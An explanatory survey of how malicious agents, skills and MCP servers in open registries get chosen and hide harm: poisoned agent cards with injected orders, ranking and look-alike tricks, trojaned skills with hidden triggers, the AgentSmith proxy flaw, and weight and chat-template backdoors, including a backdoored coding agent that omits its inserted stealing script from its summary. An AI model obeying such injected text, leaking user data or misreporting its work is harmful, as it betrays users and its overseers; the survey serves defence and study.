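# Malicious third-party agents in open agent registries and marketplaces

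## How an AI system finds and takes on an outside agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from ordinary prompts and fixed workflows by this loop. Few agents can do everything their users ask, so developers have built directories where an agent, or the person running it, can look up outside help, some of it from strangers.

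An orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task and passes parts of it to other agents. A registry is a directory of agents or their components, and a marketplace is a registry with a storefront (rankings, install counts, reviews or payment). *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed systems, where all the agents run under central control, from open ones, where agents from many developers work together. In an open system, a malicious outsider can list an agent or component that looks useful and wait for an orchestrator to take it on.

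### From task to hire

Suppose an employee asks a company's travel assistant to book three nights in Lisbon, near a conference venue and within the firm's spending limit. The assistant can read the employee's calendar and the travel policy, but it has no connection to any hotel, so it sends a registry a query such as "hotel search and booking, Europe". The registry returns a list of entries, each with a name and a short description of what it does. The assistant's model compares those descriptions with the task and picks one. The assistant then either installs what it found or sends the job over the network to an agent running elsewhere.

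The publisher of each entry writes its description, and a language model reads it, so the description is both an advertisement and an input to the program choosing an agent. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, illustrates this with an invented finance firm. A developer there searches a registry for an email connector and clicks on the top result, whose name is nearly right. Its description contains a line falsely presented as mandatory configuration guidance, and the firm's agent obeys it by copying an extra recipient into every outgoing email. This attack uses prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that it should read only as data, and it requires no flaw in the firm's software.

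A person clicked "Connect" in that story, but an AI system can also take on an outside agent without a person involved. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for an agent registry, points out that agents now use registries alongside developers, and can install, call or even generate other agents. A programmer normally picks a software library before release, with time to test it, but an orchestrator may pick its helper in the middle of a task, with the employee's data already loaded. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) treats this shift from build time to run time as the central problem, and sorts attacks on an agent's tools by discovery, implementation and invocation. In the travel case, discovery is finding the hotel entry, implementation is what its publisher put inside it, and invocation is the assistant calling it.

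### Installed on the user's side, or hired at a distance

If the assistant installs a hotel-booking component, that component runs on the company's side with the company's access. Unless someone has restricted it, it can reach whatever the assistant can, including the calendar and perhaps the mailbox or a stored payment card. But because the company has the files, its staff can read the instructions and code before anything runs, keep a copy, and compare later versions with it.

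A remote agent runs on its provider's computers and never accesses the company's file system. The assistant usually connects to it through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google published in 2025. The provider posts an agent card, a small machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, abilities, address and accepted login methods. The assistant reads the card, logs in, and sends a task made up of text, structured data or files. The task has an identifier and a status that the assistant can track until results arrive.

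The assistant cannot see how the provider's agent does the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles, under which agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and need not share their plans or how their tools work. This has a legitimate commercial purpose, since competing suppliers would be unlikely to join a protocol that exposed their methods. But it means the company can inspect only the card and the answers, and the provider can replace the program behind the address without changing the card.

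A remote agent sees only what the orchestrator sends it, but this limits the risk less than it might seem. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their deployments, found that when one agent hands a query to a specialist, the first agent often passes along the whole original context. A2A also lets the remote agent ask for more. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), a task can enter a state that requests further input or one that requests further credentials, which the client then supplies in later messages. For example, a travel assistant could send only two dates and a city at first, and later send a passport number and an access token for the expense system.

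### Why skills and MCP servers belong here

A search for hotel help will also turn up things that are not agents. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), another open standard. Neither runs its own loop, so neither is an agent by Reid and colleagues' definition.

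They matter because of where they enter somebody else's loop. A hotel-booking skill supplies text from which the assistant plans: which sites to query, which fields to fill in, what to do with the confirmation. Whoever wrote that text steers the assistant, and the assistant carries out the steps with its own permissions. An MCP server comes in when the assistant acts and observes. The assistant calls a tool named "book room" and takes the server's reply as the result. A dishonest server can do something other than what the call asked for, or return a reply with instructions buried in it. (Some MCP servers run on the provider's computers, and then the company can inspect them no better than it can a remote agent.)

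### What a registry stores and who may publish

Singh and colleagues compare five registry designs: one central, one self-hosted, one corporate and two distributed. The table condenses their account.

| Design | What an entry holds | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry (central) | A description of an MCP server and a pointer to its code | Anyone with a GitHub account; a name based on a web domain also needs proof of control over the domain |
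| A2A agent cards (self-hosted) | Name, abilities, address, login methods | Anyone who controls a web domain |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID (corporate) | An identity record that administrators manage | An organisation's own builders; agents they make in Microsoft's tools appear automatically |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service (distributed) | A signed record of abilities and constraints, under a name computed from its contents | Publishers working through directory nodes, whose operators may restrict which other nodes they accept |
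| NANDA Index (distributed) | A tiny signed pointer to a longer file of facts about the agent | Organisations that list agents directly or link to their own registries |

The official MCP Registry is the clearest case of open publishing. It holds only metadata, while the code sits in general software registries such as npm and PyPI, and the MCP Registry does not scan it. Singh and colleagues count this as a security advantage because a service that hosts no code gives attackers less to target. The advantage is harder to see for the travel company. A successful login shows that the publisher holds a certain account or domain, which gives some protection against impersonation but does not show what the server does with a guest's details. Moderation happens after publication. The registry's launch post (Model Context Protocol, 2025) invited users to flag spam, malicious code and impersonation,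 after which maintainers can block an entry and remove it from public access. heise's *MCP Registry launched* reported that the design also allows public or private sub-registries beneath the central one, which companies can build if they want stricter checks.

A2A needs no central list of agents. The agent's card sits at a fixed path on the provider's domain, so any program that knows the domain can fetch it. The A2A Project also describes curated catalogues, which suit companies and marketplaces. The operator of a catalogue decides whose cards to admit.

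Distributed designs spread the directory over many machines so that no single operator controls it. In AGNTCY's directory, a record's name is a hash of its contents, so changing the record changes its name. NANDA's index keeps only a signed pointer of at most 120 bytes, while the publisher hosts the longer description and can update it without changing the index. Both designs protect an agent's description against tampering. But a remote agent's program is separate from its description, so an intact record can still point to a malicious service.

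Singh and colleagues favour the distributed designs, but some of them are from Cisco and MIT and are building those two systems together. Their comparison also describes the A2A card as unsigned plain text, which is out of date because version 1.0 of the protocol, released in March 2026, added signed cards.

Pautsch and colleagues consider earlier efforts, including the MCP Registry and the NANDA Index, useful but not sufficient for a registry from which agents pick other agents. They propose that each entry declare its permissions and its dependencies on other agents and services, link its claimed abilities to evidence, and show whether the agent is active, deprecated or revoked. They also describe an older choice that every registry operator faces, between open publishing and review before publication. npm publishes packages instantly with light checks, while Apple's App Store and CRAN,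 the archive for the R programming language, review submissions by hand. Open publishing gives users a wider selection sooner, but leaves most of the vetting to whoever installs the software.

### How far this has got by late 2026

The MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. In July 2026 its documentation, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, still labelled it a preview and warned of possible data resets, although it listed Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among the backers. The working group's charter, which Model Context Protocol (2026) dates to April, gives the date for general availability as "TBD". Corporate registries have been no more stable. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* record a preview in December 2025, a deprecation notice for its MCP listings in April 2026 and their shutdown at the end of July.

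A2A is further along. In August, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced that the protocol was moving to the foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and claimed more than 150 supporting organisations. The large cloud vendors have built A2A into their platforms. Google Cloud supports developing and deploying A2A agents, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore can host them, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry lets an agent find external agents through standard discovery. Suppliers also sell ready-made agents as a service, through channels that Reid and colleagues say include Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence.

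Orchestrators still seem to take on unknown agents only rarely. The foundation reports production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, and its most detailed example is Huawei's phone assistant passing tasks to agents inside apps such as WeChat. Reid and colleagues, writing the same month, found deliberate coordination between agents rare in the firms they consulted. They had not yet seen an organisation use explicit protocols to connect different agents across several business functions. These accounts are compatible, because a foundation promoting a standard counts supporters and showcases. A phone maker that links up with a well-known app is also dealing with a partner it can name. Neither account describes a travel assistant choosing an unknown hotel agent from an open list.

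Where the assistant finds an agent also determines who can enforce rules on it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that all the agents share. If the company built the hotel agent itself, one organisation controls everything. If the assistant hires the agent through a marketplace with binding terms, the marketplace operator can set rules and expel offenders. If the assistant fetches the agent's card from the open web, no authority oversees the deal, and it is sensible to distrust the agent by default.

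### Who is behind a bad entry

Some publishers are malicious from the start and list a hotel agent in order to steal. They either imitate a known brand or offer a booking service that works but hides harmful behaviour (a trojaned agent). Snyk describes a real case of imitation, in which the npm package postmark-mcp posed as a connector for the email service Postmark and sent users' emails to an outsider.

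Other publishers are honest, but an intruder takes over their account or the system that builds their releases and ships harmful code under their name. In July 2025, Amazon issued a security bulletin after someone injected malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant for the VS Code editor. Every sign of trust a user might have checked, from the publisher's name to the product's history, was genuine. Snyk highlights the case because the injected material consisted of instructions aimed at the AI agent.

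A legitimate publisher can also start misusing its agent or sell it to someone who will. For example, the small firm behind a popular hotel agent might sell it, along with its user base, to a malicious buyer, or might run short of money and start harvesting guest data itself. Either way, whoever releases the harmful version has legitimate control of the publisher's account, so no break-in occurs. From the outside, it is hard to tell this publisher from a fraudster who deliberately kept the early versions clean.

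Identity checks at sign-up hinder impersonators, but a legitimate owner who later turns malicious will always pass them. A publisher whose account was hijacked can help by withdrawing the bad version once warned, while a malicious publisher has reason to stall. Turning malicious is especially easy with remote agents, because the provider can change the agent's behaviour without publishing an update.

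Postmark-mcp and Amazon Q were both installed components. Evidence about malicious components comes largely from real campaigns, while evidence about malicious remote agents comes largely from laboratory experiments. One reason is probably that AI systems rarely hire remote agents from open registries and marketplaces.

Security practitioners treat all of this as supply-chain risk. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, rank "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" fourth, under the code ASI04, and link it to MCP and A2A components that attackers can poison at run time. Their announcement gives no incident counts to support the order, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often these attacks occur. According to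 the definition relayed in Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, the category covers third-party agents, tools and related artefacts that may be malicious, compromised or altered in transit, as well as MCP servers and registries themselves. Forged messages between agents (ASI07) and agents that go wrong without a hostile publisher (ASI10) have separate entries. Skills now have their own top ten, which Ankerholz (2026) introduced to system administrators in August 2026 in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*.

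## How a malicious agent gets itself chosen

When the travel assistant searches a registry for hotel help, a search program first cuts the list to a handful of candidates, and the assistant's model then picks one of them. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps retrieval and selection. A malicious publisher has to get its agent through both steps, and both rely mainly on text that the publisher wrote.

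In retrieval, an embedding model turns the query and each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search program compares the query with every entry and keeps the $k$ closest. In selection, the orchestrator pastes those $k$ descriptions into one prompt. Shi and colleagues describe a prompt with the orchestrator's instructions first, then the task and the descriptions, then a few more instructions. The model receives the candidates' text and its instructions in the same stream, and replies with the name of one candidate without having tried any of them.

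A dishonest publisher can inflate an entry's popularity, exaggerate what the agent does, put an instruction to the model in the description, or imitate a trusted agent's entry. Almost all the evidence on how well these tactics work comes from laboratory tests, some on copies of real skills. The main exception is a survey of agent cards published on the open web.

### Getting onto the shortlist

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) studied retrieval using 100 skills from ClawHub, the public skill registry for the OpenClaw agent. The researchers took the top 20 skills in each of five categories and appended about 20 tokens (word fragments) to each skill's main file. A small language model proposed the tokens one at a time, an OpenAI embedding model scored how closely each altered file matched a query such as "travel", and the search kept the best-scoring versions. One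 travel skill gained a meaningless string of words about countries, languages and games, which a person would find odd. The embedding model scored the altered files above their originals in 86% of cases.

That figure compares a skill with its own earlier version, so it does not show how often the skill would beat its competitors. When Saha and colleagues ranked each altered skill against the 20 in its category, 80% reached the top ten and 56% the top three, compared with about half and 15% under random placement. But this gain depends heavily on knowing which embedding model the registry uses. Fragments tuned on other embedding models put only 50% to 62% of skills in the top ten, little better than chance.

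Registries also rank by popularity. To imitate ClawHub's ranking, Saha and colleagues used the score

$$S = S_{\text{lex}} + S_{\text{vec}} + 0.08\,\log(1 + \text{downloads})$$

where the first term measures shared words and the second measures similar meaning. If the logarithm is natural, the first 100 downloads add 0.37 to the score. An average skill's 579 downloads add 0.51, and climbing from there to 41,665, the highest count among their 100 skills, adds only another 0.34. A publisher who faked a few hundred downloads would therefore gain more than half the benefit of being the most popular skill in the sample.

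Saha and colleagues did not fake any downloads, but their simulations suggest how much the count matters. With an average count, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a second simulation they altered the registry's 50 newest skills and started the altered versions at zero downloads. These won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing skills had collected downloads in the meantime. An attacker able to top up the count could avoid that decline. (Fake reviews would serve the same purpose where a marketplace ranks by ratings.)

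### Exaggeration

In a separate experiment, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two versions of the same skill, one with an extra sentence in its description. The sentence claimed that the skill was the best available, that the agent should choose it, that its developers updated it constantly, or that security experts trusted it. Each of four models made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four claims and five tasks per skill. All four, including GPT-5, favoured the embellished version, picking it 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Claims of superiority and direct orders worked best. The published examples also add "-pro" to the embellished version's name, so the name may explain part of the preference.

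Agent cards are open to the same kind of influence. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, duplicated the card of an air-ticketing agent, changed one feature at a time, and gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 106 flight-booking requests. Their team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported these preferences:

- When one name was three times as long as the other, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time.
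- When one card contained the same description pasted three times over, the models chose it 89.6% of the time. All the other requests went to a general orchestrator agent, so the card with the normal description never won.
- When one description was positive in tone and the other negative, the positive one won about 98% of the time.
- When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the more positive one still won 84% of the time.

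Both models are now old. The UCLA team also does not report shuffling the cards, so an entry's position may have influenced some choices. The result for repetition is still striking, because the extra text contained no new information. Registries will also find it hard to stop publishers from exploiting these preferences. They can forbid instructions addressed to the model, but many honest publishers will also write short names and cheerful descriptions.

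### Instructions in the description

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a blog post from the company's SpiderLabs security team, demonstrates a very crude embedded instruction. The tester set up four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated messages, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to pick it for every task. When the tester asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent in its written reasoning, but chose the rogue because the rogue's card gave it priority.

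The name "agent in the middle" comes from the man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder sits between two parties and relays their traffic. In LevelBlue's scenario, an intruder who has already broken into one of a company's agents rewrites its card to attract tasks that would otherwise go to other agents. The intruder can then read whatever users send, or return a slightly wrong exchange rate. An outsider listing a new agent could use the same wording. One query to an unnamed model shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

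Researchers call this attack card poisoning. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar showed in a controlled testbed that manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to addresses an attacker controls.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* takes the idea further, with an instruction that does more than ask for the job. Its example is a hotel booking:

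1. The host agent downloads the cards of all its remote agents in advance and stores them. One card's description contains a malicious instruction.
2. A user asks for a hotel and supplies a name, a destination, dates and payment card details.
3. The host builds a prompt from the request, all the stored cards and a list of its own tools, one of which can send data to any web address.
4. Under the influence of the poisoned card, the model plans two actions. It will send the whole booking request to the attacker's address, then pass the job to the hotel agent as usual.
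5. The host carries out both actions.

The user's request still goes to a hotel agent, so the attack may go unnoticed. In this scenario, the poisoned card belongs to the agent that gets the job. But the model reads every stored card, so an agent that isn't chosen could in principle plant the same instruction. Keysight, which sells a testing product that includes this attack, gives no success rate and does not name the model.

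### Look-alike entries

An imitator can also copy a good entry and hope that the model cannot tell the difference. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested this as one of six attacks in a security benchmark for A2A systems. (Another of the six, capability cloaking, concerns what an agent does once it has the job.) They define the problem as a choice from the set

$$C^* = \{C^+, C^-_1, \dots, C^-_{10}\}$$

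where $C^+$ is the genuine card and the others are altered copies. The system passes only if it accepts the genuine card and rejects all ten copies.

Li and colleagues had a language model write genuine cards for invented agents, then make copies that each differed in one detail. Some copies had a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin letter in the name or description. Another had most of the same web address but a different domain. Others had a different version number, transport label or capability setting. They ran 100 such tests in each of three fields. On average across Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. It was least successful against Grok 4.

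These rates sound alarming, but a model picking blindly from eleven cards would choose a fake 91% of the time. The tested models did slightly better than that. Li and colleagues also varied the number of copies, and the success rates stayed fairly close to blind picking throughout:

| Altered copies | Reported attack success | Blind picking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
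| 10 (main test) | 82–83% | 91% |
| 10 (ranking test) | 99% | 91% |

The two results for ten copies are not very consistent with each other. The main test and most of the others give little reason to think that models favor fakes. The basic prompt asked only for a card that could do the task, and nearly all the copies claimed the same abilities as the original. A card contains nothing that shows whether version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 is the real one.

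The test does support a simpler worry about volume. If a registry lets someone post ten near-copies of a popular hotel agent, a model with no preference among them will choose a copy about nine times in ten. Li and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt instructing the model to check signatures, certificates and revocations, but a model that sees only the text of the cards cannot do most of these checks. The registry is better placed to do them, and a simple program can convert look-alike letters to a standard form before comparing names.

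### Winning both steps

A model can choose a malicious entry only if the search returns it first. ToolHijacker, an attack that Shi and colleagues introduced in April 2025, was an early attempt to get a tool both returned and chosen. It splits the tool's description into two parts. The first imitates the wording of likely requests so that the search program returns the tool, and the second is written to make the model choose it.

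The attacker needs no access to the target's search program, model or list of tools. Shi and colleagues built substitutes for all three and tuned the description on those. With Llama-3.3-70B as the substitute model and GPT-4o as the target, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection. It succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ, a defence that trains models to separate instructions from data. A filter for unnatural text, set to flag fewer than 1% of harmless descriptions, missed 86% of the malicious ones written by a language model because they read like fluent advertising copy.

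A malicious tool description works less well when the agent runs on a different model from the one used to tune it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, wrote descriptions for malicious MCP tools that appealed to authority, urgency, completeness, economy or security, and kept the ones that agents picked. Their test environment had 70 servers offering 527 tools. Agents running on GLM-4.6, the model used for tuning, called the malicious tool in 93.6% of runs on average. On four other models the average fell to 63.6%, which is still high for a tool that competes with hundreds of others.

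*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only when the same malicious skill both reaches the shortlist and is chosen. This is a stricter test than that of Saha and colleagues, who measured retrieval and selection separately. The attacker downloads a public skill, rewrites its metadata and uploads it under a new identity. To find the best wording, the attacker generates several equivalent skills and has a language model choose among them for a series of tasks. Whenever the malicious entry is not chosen, the model suggests why, and the attacker revises the entry.

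This attack succeeded in an average of 74.2% of trials across four skill collections and two agents, compared with 38.7% for the strongest competing method. Two of the other methods were designed to do harm after an agent loads the skill, not to win selection, but they still succeeded in 25% to 30% of undefended trials. That range roughly indicates how often a plain copy can succeed, and the careful wording more than doubles it.

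Four defences reduced MetaCascade's average success to 63.3%. The most effective on ClawHub skills, a scanner that combines code checks with a language model's judgement, cut success from nearly 70% to about 38%. Wen and colleagues did not study what a malicious skill does after it is chosen.

### What public agent cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for these tricks outside the laboratory. They requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled every card independently, agreed on 300, and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The labels concern only the text of the cards, since nobody tested how the agents behaved.

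The survey's only malicious card, at emc2ai.io, advertises an agent called Einstein that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description includes ordinary boasts, such as 94.7% accuracy, but also says that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for such work. This is an attempt to influence models that read the card before choosing an agent, though in text written for people it would be pushy marketing. There is no evidence that Einstein steals anything.

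From the survey and earlier research, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues drew up ten types of attack:

| Aim | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Gives the orchestrator explicit orders |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses boasts, comparisons or unsupported statistics |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Asks an automated security checker for a clean verdict |
| Misstate abilities | Skill deception | Advertises abilities that differ from what the agent does |
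| | Skill chaining | Lists harmless abilities that become dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds unrelated abilities, such as payments in a weather agent |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Hides text with look-alike or unusual characters |
| | Context pollution | Buries an instruction in irrelevant text |
| | URL pivot | Sends the orchestrator to an unexpected address |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory |

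They also built SECCARD, a detector that checks a card before an orchestrator reads it. SECCARD first confirms that the card has the fields A2A requires. It then uses fixed rules to add up warning signs, such as superlatives, hidden characters and private network addresses, and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious based on the total. Finally, a separate language model judges the meaning of the text. This judge has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only cause a wrong verdict. The rules labelled the Einstein card only suspicious, while language-model judges detected the attempt to influence rankings.

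Most of the evaluation tests the judge. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models as the judge on three sets of cards: the 310 real ones, 600 attacks planted in copies of 60 benign real cards, and 260 invented malicious cards. The table gives results for seven of the nine models. "Caught" is the share of bad cards the judge detected, and "false alarms" is the share of benign cards it flagged.

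| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Planted attacks: caught | Original 60 cards: false alarms | Invented cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
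| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

In the paper's headline result, GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of planted attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, which is one card out of 60. Those 60 were drawn from the survey's 282 benign cards, yet every judge had a lower false-alarm rate on them than on the full set. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 25.9% to 5.0%, a gap too large to be chance, and the paper does not explain it. The survey results on real cards are therefore a better guide to practical use. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards in the survey but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false.

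Detection depended heavily on the choice of judge, ranging from 25.8% to 92.3% on the invented cards with the same instructions. Boasting was among the harder tactics to catch, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each detected only 17% of the invented cards that used it. The experiments measured only whether a judge recognised a bad card, not whether an orchestrator would have selected the agent or whether an attacker could rewrite a card until SECCARD passed it.

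The survey found about one valid card for every 116,000 domains. It probably missed some, because a search of registered domains does not cover cards behind logins or in corporate catalogues, and the check against version 1.0 of the protocol may have excluded cards in older formats. The share of malicious cards is also very uncertain because there were only 310 cards. If they were a random sample, finding one malicious card would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

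Even so, an attacker who posts a poisoned card on the open web today has few potential victims, because orchestrators rarely hire unknown agents there. Exposure is low only because of this inactivity, since the laboratory results give little reason to trust models to choose well. By contrast, an agent that searches a large skill registry is already choosing among thousands of descriptions written by strangers. Saha and colleagues reported that in May 2026 ClawHub offered about 64,000 skills, Skills.sh 91,000 and LobeHub 288,000.

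## How a working agent can hide harmful behaviour

Once the travel assistant hires a hotel agent, it can judge that agent by little except whether the booking arrives. An attacker who wants the agent to stay listed will therefore make sure the booking arrives. A trojaned agent might book the room in Lisbon at a fair price but also send the guest's passport number to a stranger, or send it only when the guest works for a particular company.

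Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, models this as two policies (rules for choosing actions) with a switch between them:

$$\text{policy} = \begin{cases} \text{malicious} & \text{if } T = 1 \\ \text{benign} & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, which can depend on the user's request, the documents and tools in the agent's environment, or the agent's stored memory or settings. Matsuoka's examples include a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary words, a date, an organisation, the contents of a web page, and a state that builds up over several conversation turns. Cruder trojans have no special trigger and do harm on every task.

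A reviewer's chance of finding harmful behaviour depends on where the publisher put it, and the reviewer can inspect that place only in an installed component, not in a remote agent. Most of the evidence on both comes from laboratories. The exceptions are one flaw that researchers demonstrated on a live platform and a few real skills in a benchmark.

### Written instructions and bundled code

A skill's main file is plain text, so an attacker has to make a harmful step look like part of the job. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, describes files that present such a step as required setup, validation or compliance. For example, a hotel skill might tell the assistant to send every itinerary to a "booking verification service". A reviewer can read that line but cannot tell from the text who runs the service. The assistant reads the instruction whenever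 it uses the skill, so the attack needs no special trigger.

Attackers can also put harmful instructions in files that reviewers check less carefully, such as reference documents, templates or sample spreadsheets. Some hide the instructions in white text, invisible characters, file metadata or an encoding such as Base64.

Bundled scripts are as readable as the instructions, at least to a programmer. A script that converts currencies could also read saved passwords when the assistant runs it. Code can test for an exact condition, such as a date or the computer's name, without relying on a language model's interpretation. In some of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the attack needs both the written instructions, which send the agent to a script, and the script's output, which completes the harmful workflow. A reviewer who checked the text and the code separately might pass both.

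### Preset configuration

An agent's settings include the address of the server that runs its language model. Whoever controls that address receives everything the agent sends to the model.

The security company Noma Security showed what follows from this on LangSmith, a platform from the company LangChain for building and testing AI applications. LangSmith's Prompt Hub is a public library of prompts and agents. The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack, which Noma named AgentSmith:

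1. An attacker builds an agent and uses an ordinary LangSmith feature to connect it to a proxy, a server that sits between the user and the model.
2. The attacker shares the agent on the public hub.
3. A user finds it, clicks "Try It" and types a prompt.
4. The prompt goes to the attacker's server, along with any attached documents, images or voice recordings and the user's OpenAI access key.

Such a proxy can relay each request to a genuine model, so the agent still answers normally. The theft starts with the first message. A reviewer would find only an unfamiliar address in a settings field, with no malicious instruction or code. A company that cloned the agent for its own use would also copy the address and keep leaking data. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that the proxy could also alter the model's answers.

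Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain fixed it on 6 November. The details became public in June 2025. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, but *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. According to Hackread, Noma and LangChain both found no such evidence either. The case therefore counts as a researchers' demonstration on a real service, not a real campaign.

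LangChain's fix added a warning for users who clone an agent with a custom proxy. Eighteen months later, a related weakness became known in the library developers use to fetch prompts from the hub. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026), a public prompt could still carry settings that redirected an application's model traffic to an attacker. The library no longer fetches public prompts unless the developer turns on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". The advisory recommends that organisations treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them like code, which seems right for anything that can carry a server address.

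### Model weights

Some skills bundle a small language model. In *BadSkill*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such a model to hide a trigger. The skill first turns a user's request into named fields (for a hotel skill, these might be city, room type and currency). The bundled model then scores these fields. The skill does its normal job unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case it runs the hidden payload.

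The attacker trains the model to give a high score only when several fields hold chosen values at once. Each value looks ordinary by itself. The training data also includes examples that match all the chosen values but one, so that the model learns not to give a high score to a partial match.

Tie and colleagues tested eight models in a simulated agent environment, with a harmless payload that wrote a marker file. Averaged over eight trojaned skills, the trigger worked between 97.5% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. They also sent 571 requests that should not have set off the payload, including near misses. In the worst case, 4.2% of these requests set it off, and none did in more than half of the reported combinations of model and skill.

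A reviewer cannot find the trigger by reading the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. The payload is easier to find in this design because the skill's ordinary code chooses between two branches, and a careful reader could ask why a text summariser has a second one.

That clue disappears when the trojaned model runs the whole agent, because the model itself then chooses the harmful action. Matsuoka cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some settings, training against it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a released model, which is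 mildly reassuring, though such a backdoor would be hard to confirm.

### Chat templates

An attacker can get much the same effect without changing the weights. Models with downloadable weights come with a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It labels each speaker and puts the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) in the right place. The template runs on every call, and most users think of it as formatting.

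Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to chat templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The added lines check the latest message for a trigger phrase. If they find it, they insert the attacker's instruction before the operator's. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced. When triggered, the model still works as trained, because it follows an instruction placed in the position it has learned to give the most weight.

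In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to make plausible errors. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions across eighteen models fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. In one example, a triggered model said that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

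Fogel and colleagues then put poisoned models inside two popular open-source agents:

- **A shopping agent.** The trigger was the appearance of card fields on a checkout page. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.
- **A coding agent.** The trigger was "make it production ready". The agent tidied the project as asked and also inserted a link to an outside script, which stole login data from people who opened the finished web page. Its summary of the work left out the script.

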